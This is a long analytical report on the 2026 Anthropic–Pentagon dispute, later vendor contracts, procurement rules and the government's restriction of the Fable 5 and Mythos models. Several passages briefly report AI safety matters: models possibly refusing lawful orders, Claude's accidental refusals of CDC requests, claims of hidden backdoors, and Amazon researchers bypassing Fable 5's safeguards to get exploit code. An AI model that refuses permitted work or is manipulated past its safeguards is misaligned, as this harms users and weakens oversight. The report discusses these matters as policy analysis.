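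An exception allows an agency head to act before giving notice when an urgent national security interest requires it. The agency head may delay the notice only as long as the emergency requires, and must then hear the company's response as soon as practicable and change the decision if the response warrants it. Anthropic received the FASCSA notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The company argued that Hegseth had skipped the required steps without qualifying for the exception. The Pentagon could cite a war that had just begun and Claude's presence on its classified networks. But it had also decided to keep using Claude for up to six months, which would have left ample time for a 30-day notice.

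Both statutes limit what officials can do once they have made the findings. Officials can reject a supplier that fails a security standard or whose bid scores badly on supply-chain risk. They can also order a contractor not to use a supplier as a subcontractor. FASCSA adds the power to find that a company is not a "responsible source". These powers apply to government purchases and to the work contractors do for the government.

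### How far the ban reached

Hegseth's post went much further than either statute. Read literally, its ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have stopped a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. It would also have stopped a cloud provider with military contracts from selling computing power to Anthropic.

The formal letter under Section 3252 concerned the use of Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's covered systems. In court, the government said the letter's legal effect was to exclude the company, as a contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems. The Pentagon's regulations also do not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on March 5 that the designation applied only where they used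 Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

The wording of the letter supports that reading, though the reading suited Anthropic, which needed to reassure its customers. But the Pentagon was also removing Claude from systems that Section 3252 does not cover. On March 5 its chief information officer told staff to take Anthropic's products off all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. He said the ban applied to all contracts with defence companies and had to be written into current and future ones.

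The government eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. Its lawyers asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he lacked the authority to order such a ban. But he never withdrew the post, and when the court considered temporarily blocking his order in March, the government's lawyers would not agree to a block on that ban.

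Contractors had to decide what to do before any of this was settled. Several law firms warned clients about the order's possible reach and suggested they reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have punished a company that ignored the post by denying it the next contract. A contractor could therefore have good reason to drop Claude even if its lawyers thought the order was illegal.

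### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the President and the officials he appoints should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. Voters can replace the President and Congress can forbid a weapon or a form of surveillance, but neither has such control over Anthropic's terms of service. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the military's powers would depend on its suppliers' opinions, and a supplier could change its conditions at the next contract renewal.

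People can also disagree about what the two limits cover, such as when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much a human must do before a weapon stops being fully autonomous. In a war, a commander may have no time to settle the question. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

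If Michael's account is accurate, his objection is serious, because a crew under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But he was describing an offer to relax the limits in particular cases. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The company also could not detect or stop a breach, so any "veto" depended on the Pentagon choosing to keep to the contract.

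Michael's memorandum also argued that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or a backdoor, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The claim about disabling or changing Claude was wrong, because a model does not change after Anthropic hands it over and the company cannot access it on the Pentagon's systems. The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had such access.

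The Pentagon had a better argument about what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. The company could train its moral and policy views into the next model without telling the Pentagon, and the model might then refuse a lawful order in combat. This is plausible because developers already train models to refuse some requests, and no set of tests can cover every order a commander might give. Accidental refusals matter too. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Nothing in the record suggests malice, but a soldier could not safely wait for a fix.

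This argument applies to every developer, which is a problem for the Pentagon. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Anthropic differed from other developers in that officials no longer trusted it, and they cited its public statements, its refusal of the contract terms and the question about the operation.

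Little in Anthropic's earlier record justified that distrust. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force, and had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2. Officials could answer that they learned something new about the company when it fought them in public as a war approached. The two courts that heard the case disagreed about whether that was enough.

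### Anthropic's case

Amodei defended the two limits with different arguments. On weapons, he supported partly autonomous systems like those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic had never tested Claude for this purpose. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept.

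This is a manufacturer's argument, and it is easier to defend than a claim to decide military policy. An aircraft parts maker can refuse to certify a part for a use it has not tested. The military might reply that it tests its own weapons and has at least as much reason as Anthropic to avoid weapons that shoot the wrong people. Whether the contract limit is needed depends on how far one trusts those tests, given that the secretary has just ordered officials to remove "blockers" to testing and certification and has set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

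Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from surveillance, because the law was written before this technology existed. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently the work of combining them limited what officials could learn about any one person. AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once. In the emails, Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

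On mass surveillance, the two sides disagreed about more than reliability. A better model would make such surveillance easier, so Anthropic's objection would grow stronger as Claude improved. Amodei also accepted that some of the uses he wanted to forbid might be legal. The Pentagon objected to a company forbidding legal uses, because in a democracy Congress is supposed to fix gaps in the law. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell a tool for those uses, and that the Pentagon could still pursue them with a tool bought from someone else.

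That answer is persuasive as long as the buyer has another supplier. Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so a refusal by Anthropic would for a time have worked almost like a ban. Amodei offered a smooth handover to address this problem. His offer strengthens the case for simply ending the contract and weakens the case for the designation.

### The phase-out

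Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* noted that the US attacked Iran just after the Pentagon and Anthropic broke with each other. The military entered the war still using Claude, which it had just decided to remove. Anthropic's March 9 complaint cited reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its most important missions, and later press accounts described Claude as part of the military's targeting systems.

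In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He replied that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The two limits evidently left the military free to use Claude to help choose targets, as long as a human made the decision. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic was trying to control operations, but also shows how little the limits did to prevent harm in an ordinary war.

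The wartime use also weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. If they thought Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, they took a large risk by using it in the war for months. But they had no replacement ready on the classified networks, and removing Claude immediately could have been more dangerous than keeping it.

The Pentagon missed its own deadline for moving off Anthropic's models. The six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ran out in late August, and the chief information officer's 180 days ended on September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven, which the data company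 Palantir runs, grew out of the project Google left in 2018.

In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. But according to press reports, Claude was still running in Maven only days earlier. If those reports were right, Michael's September statement was mistaken or covered only part of the system. In April, during the phase-out, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also began using Mythos, one of Anthropic's newer models, according to news reports.

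Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had ordered the change, so he had reason to praise it. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the difference mostly on features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents or work inside his email, so his remark is not a fair comparison of the models.

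Michael also told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, because the leading developer changes so often. That is a good reason to buy from several suppliers, and the Pentagon could have done so without declaring one of them a security risk.

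## How other developers and public buyers responded

The Pentagon had begun looking for other suppliers before it designated Anthropic. By February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted that both accept the same standard. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", but OpenAI reached one four days later.

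On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which questions the deals, notes that SpaceX by then included xAI. The designation did not lead other developers to refuse the Pentagon's business in solidarity. It is harder to tell whether it changed their safety practice, and the answer differs by developer.

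### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published part of its contract on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI also announced three red lines: its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens in a "social credit" system. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

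The published contract language is narrower than the red lines. It forbids the Pentagon to let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon's policy stopped requiring human control, and no law or regulation required it, the ban would no longer apply. The ban on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

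The February text on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and cited existing law. It did not address Amodei's objection that existing law lets the government buy sensitive records without a warrant. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed that objection by adding language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

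The amendment brought OpenAI close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. On its face, it goes further than Anthropic's position because it covers tracking individuals as well as mass surveillance. But it forbids only deliberate surveillance, and Amodei had also worried that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published passages give that claim limited support. They tie only one policy to a particular version, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, and they cite it for its testing requirements. The sentence on human control has no date. OpenAI may have secured firmer wording in the parts it did not publish.

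OpenAI relies more on technical control than on contract wording. The Pentagon reaches the models through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and can update its own filters and classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). OpenAI employees with security clearances also work alongside the users. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. Anthropic could not monitor the military's use of Claude in these ways, so OpenAI is much better able to notice a breach.

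The company also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it does not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. The argument is good when applied to weapons that must keep working when the enemy jams their communications, but weaker for weapons with a reliable link, which could in principle get their targets from a model in a data centre.

The Pentagon's acceptance of this arrangement is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during an operation, though the company had no way to do so. OpenAI, however, can change its filters while the military is using them. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, but in that case they objected to Anthropic's attitude rather than to a supplier having technical control.

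The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work if the government had dropped Anthropic for refusing the same two uses. The contract suggests that OpenAI could do so because it let the government's own rules define most of what was forbidden and kept its safeguards in the software. Relying on the government's rules met Hegseth's demand that no company set conditions beyond the law.

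OpenAI said it signed because it thought the military needed strong models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. It said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. The blogger TheZvi argues in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI was instead happy to leave the burden to Anthropic. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

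### OpenAI's July principles

On July 8 OpenAI published a general policy for national security and police work. The announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats the three red lines from February as flat prohibitions and calls them consistent with the new principles. The principles are looser than the flat ban on directing autonomous weapons, but some later coverage, such as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats that ban as part of them.

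In the document itself, OpenAI declines to support the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". People must decide beforehand what type of target the system may attack, for how long, in what area and under what constraints, but they do not have to approve each action. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it get closer review. These terms might allow a weapon that chose and attacked its own targets within such bounds, but Anthropic's limit would probably exclude it.

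The surveillance rule forbids "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people at home. It also forbids using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage someone. But it might allow a mass programme that officials had authorized and somewhat constrained, and Amodei feared legal surveillance on a new scale. The March amendment still restricts the Pentagon more, as long as that contract lasts.

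OpenAI attributes the new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats, and doesn't mention the designation as a cause. But it argues, much as Hegseth did, that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". In August, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it does not and should not oversee the government. It promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that provide that oversight.

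This is in tension with OpenAI's February promise to verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines. The two can be reconciled, because checking whether a customer keeps to a contract differs from overseeing a government. But under the principles, OpenAI's visibility into highly sensitive work may also "appropriately be limited". The more often it is limited, the less OpenAI's classifiers can protect the red lines.

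### Google's terms and its employees' objections

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Google has not published its terms, and what is known of them comes from reporting by The Information.

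According to those reports, both sides agree that Google's models are not meant for mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", and that the Pentagon "should not" use them in these ways. This wording states what the parties intend but does not plainly forbid either use. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to both uses, which would allow mass surveillance under human oversight. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, as eWeek also reports.

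Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Of the reported terms, this one affects safety practice most directly. There is a reasonable case for it, since filters built for the public may block a military analyst's legitimate questions about explosives or cyberattacks. But OpenAI kept full discretion over its filters, so the Pentagon evidently did not insist on this term with every developer.

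A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still held that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits in Google's Pentagon contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

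Like Turner, more than 600 employees from DeepMind and Google's cloud division had objected, asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They argued that secrecy would keep them from knowing how the military used their work. In their letter, which Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes, they also warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web.

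News of the deal came a day after the letter. A 2018 letter with more than 4,000 signatures had helped end Google's part in Project Maven. The new letter had fewer signatures, which may reflect less opposition or the weaker position of Google's staff since then. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, so employees could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rules.

Google still turned down some work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. As with Maven in 2018, the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

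The limits compare as follows. No comparable limits are reported for xAI's agreement.

| | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's contract, as amended | OpenAI's July principles | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No use of force without appropriate human judgment; targeting possible after review | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
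| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | No unauthorized or unconstrained monitoring | Not intended for mass surveillance, perhaps only where human oversight is missing |
| Where the limit sits | Usage policy and contract | Contract, existing law and OpenAI's filters | Company policy | Contract |
| Who can act on a breach | Anthropic, if it learns of one | OpenAI, which can monitor use and end the contract | OpenAI, by narrowing or ending a partnership | Mainly the Pentagon; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |

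### Anthropic's limits and its pause pledge

Anthropic kept both of its limits after the designation. The Pentagon's pressure did change its terms for other military uses, but Anthropic made those concessions during the earlier talks.

Anthropic did weaken another safety commitment on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will have in place as those abilities grow. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under it, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

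Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause because of competition, as the title of Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) suggests. If one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the developer that stopped has less influence over how it arrives. The objection is that such a pledge matters most when several developers are nearly level, but none of them then has a significant lead, so the new version would not require Anthropic to pause.

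The shared date is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. The designation cannot have caused it, because Hegseth announced it three days later. The threat of designation was already public when the change was made, and the dispute had been going on since the autumn, so pressure from the Pentagon could have played some part. But the Pentagon was demanding the removal of use limits, and there is no published record of it asking for changes to the pause pledge. The new version was a complete rewrite with new public risk reports, which Anthropic is unlikely to have put together in the days around the ultimatum. Giving up one of the two limits Hegseth was complaining about would also have been a more sensible way to placate him.

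### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write a similar rule into civilian contracts. On March 6, three days after Hegseth signed the designation, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the government-wide schedule through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have overridden any conflicting vendor policy and made a company that resold another developer's model responsible for that developer's compliance.

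The draft also stated that an AI system must not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", so vendors would have had to remove any filter that enforced a usage policy. They would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. This made it less clear how the rule applied to refusals learned in training. The model might break the rule by refusing, but the government could not demand the retraining that would stop it. A developer could have read this as a reason to put its limits into training, where they were harder to remove.

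Other parts of the draft would have supported safety practice. It required vendors to report any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it, and to give agencies a way to trace and interrupt what a system was doing. It also let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the licence terms for a particular order, so an official who accepted a developer's use limits could still have bought on those terms.

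Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, presents the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". However, Holland & Knight (2026) report that GSA first circulated a draft in January, before the designation. GSA was therefore probably already planning standard terms for AI, though it may have added the ban on refusals later.

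Contractors objected, and GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a much narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government could now use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. The new version also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. Vendors that broke the rules on ideological neutrality would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they had to pay for a system's removal.

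Crowell & Moring do not say what became of the ban on refusals. Even if it survived, the narrower licence would help a vendor argue that its usual safeguards are part of the product the government bought. The change seems to have come more from contractors' complaints than from any new view of AI safety. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in its comments of August 3 but still objected to duties that developers of freely downloadable models could not carry out. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed that day, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final version since.

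### California's review of federal designations

By contrast, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company. The officer may also review other federal buying rules.

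Newsom's order does not name Anthropic, but Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) says the provision is "widely interpreted" as a response to the dispute. The order covers only "new" designations, so it may not apply to the ones from early March, and Newsday described it as a rule for the next time. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the review has no deadline. The order's legal effect is also modest, because the two federal statutes govern federal purchases and would not stop a state from buying Claude with its own money. The order mainly reassures cautious state officials that a federal designation does not settle whether they can buy from a company.

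Another part of the order may matter more for safety practice. Newsom gave officials 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology, including illegal images, harmful bias and unlawful surveillance. Developers with clear use limits would find these certifications easier to complete, so the state would be rewarding the sort of policy that the Pentagon wanted removed. The order does not specify how much weight a certification would carry.

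In late June Newsom announced that state agencies and local governments could buy Claude at half price. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) says the deal is meant to lower prices and simplify buying, and reports that the department already uses Claude to find and patch flaws in state software. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) quotes Chris Given, who heads the department, as saying that the federal designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations. If so, the designation did not deter a large public buyer, but the purchase is not evidence that California bought Claude in protest or because of Anthropic's use limits.

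### Which changes the dispute explains

Documents link only a few of these changes to the dispute. OpenAI wrote that it signed partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and the developers, and Axios' sources said the Pentagon had hurried the talks because it might soon lose Claude. California's order does not name Anthropic, but it deals with supply-chain designations and came less than four weeks after the Pentagon designated the company, so the connection is hard to doubt. Neither case involves a developer cutting back its testing or retraining its models out of fear.

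OpenAI's March amendment, its July principles, Google's contract and GSA's March draft all followed the break with Anthropic, but no document gives the designation as their cause. OpenAI's amendment made a limit stricter, whereas a frightened supplier would be expected to loosen it. Google is the developer most likely to have given way under pressure, because it agreed to adjust its filters on request two months after the government punished a rival for holding out. But Google was already negotiating over classified work in February, and it had been loosening its military policy for a year.

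Before the designation, xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic had rewritten its scaling policy, and GSA had started on its contract clause. Most importantly, Hegseth had ordered the all-lawful-uses clause in January, so developers that wanted military work would have faced that demand even if the Pentagon had let Anthropic leave without designating it. The designation showed developers what could happen if they refused, but its separate effect on the contracts they signed that spring is difficult to measure.

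## Government control over model releases, April to July 2026

The Pentagon's contract disputes were about how it could use the models it was buying. In April 2026 officials also began to press developers about who else could have a new model. By July the government had forced one developer's best models off the market and had a say in which customers were first to get another developer's models.

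### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. In tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to sell to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia so they could find and patch flaws before attackers exploited them. Anthropic also briefed the government before making the model more widely available.

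The government wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although it was trying to remove the company's products from its systems. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House was discussing the model's use in federal agencies. Even officials who disliked Anthropic accepted that its tools could help national security, or damage it in the wrong hands.

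Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations to the roughly 50 that already had access, and the White House objected. Officials worried about misuse. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the added organizations without hindering the government's use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

The worry about misuse had some support. A few members of a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and every new customer adds accounts that someone could steal. But companies without access could not use the model to fix their own software. The worry about computing power had little to do with safety, since a large customer that wants to keep its share of a scarce service has reason to object to new customers even if the product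 is harmless.

The White House seems to have relied on persuasion rather than a legal order. This was possible because Anthropic was choosing its customers one by one, so officials could dispute individual choices. Anthropic had adopted staged release to limit harm, but this also made it easier for the government to influence who got the model.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected to the draft. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a narrower version on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

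The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier models" for models with sufficiently advanced cyber capabilities, but it sets no threshold. Officials had until August 1 to design classified tests and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

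Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know during training whether the order will cover its model, though officials can share their assessments. The order also leaves out other dangers, so it would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei called on June 10 for broader and stricter rules that would require third-party tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

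Taking part is voluntary, and nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence for new models. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

A developer that takes part learns early what worries the NSA, and can discuss the list of partners before promising anyone access. The order also calls for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies may gain closer security cooperation with the government but face more probing questions about their training data, model design and test results. It also warns that 30 days may be too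 short to find some risks, and that hackers may target the sensitive details that agencies collect.

Officials could still restrict a model after reviewing it, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. The licensing clause says only that this part of the order creates no licensing power, so officials remained free to look for one in another law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law.

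### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, relying on safeguards to make Fable 5 safe enough for the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several layers of safeguards, including trained refusals and classifiers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

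Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else, according to two sources cited by Fortune (2026).

The two sides describe what followed differently. David Sacks, by then a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that a company known for safety would not cooperate (quoted in Reece, 2026). He denied that the government's action had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. A person familiar with the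 government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its later account, the company does not say whether Amodei refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. He may have thought the flaw too small to justify either step, and officials could have taken that view as a refusal.

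The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

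Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown seems to have taken longer. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute and got answers until 9:59 p.m.

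### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice requiring one company to get a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

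The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the fear about foreign intelligence services. But the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive.

It is also unclear whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a question. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Between 2009 and 2014 the Commerce Department issued three opinions treating remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and companies have relied on them since. Congress is considering a bill that would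 let the department regulate remote access, which suggests some legislators think the department lacks that power now.

The government's best reply is that repeated access can transfer some of the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the US as an export.

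Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favourable to the government. He considers its authority plausible but calls the facts murky. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled goods. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and identified no such goods. The government's case looks strongest for foreign employees who could handle the models' weights and weakest for ordinary users.

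Using an is-informed letter also affected how much scrutiny the decision got. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. He denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

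Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, though they may have reached that view only after June 12. Officials may also have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

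### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that if the government recalled every model with such a flaw, no frontier developer could release anything new.

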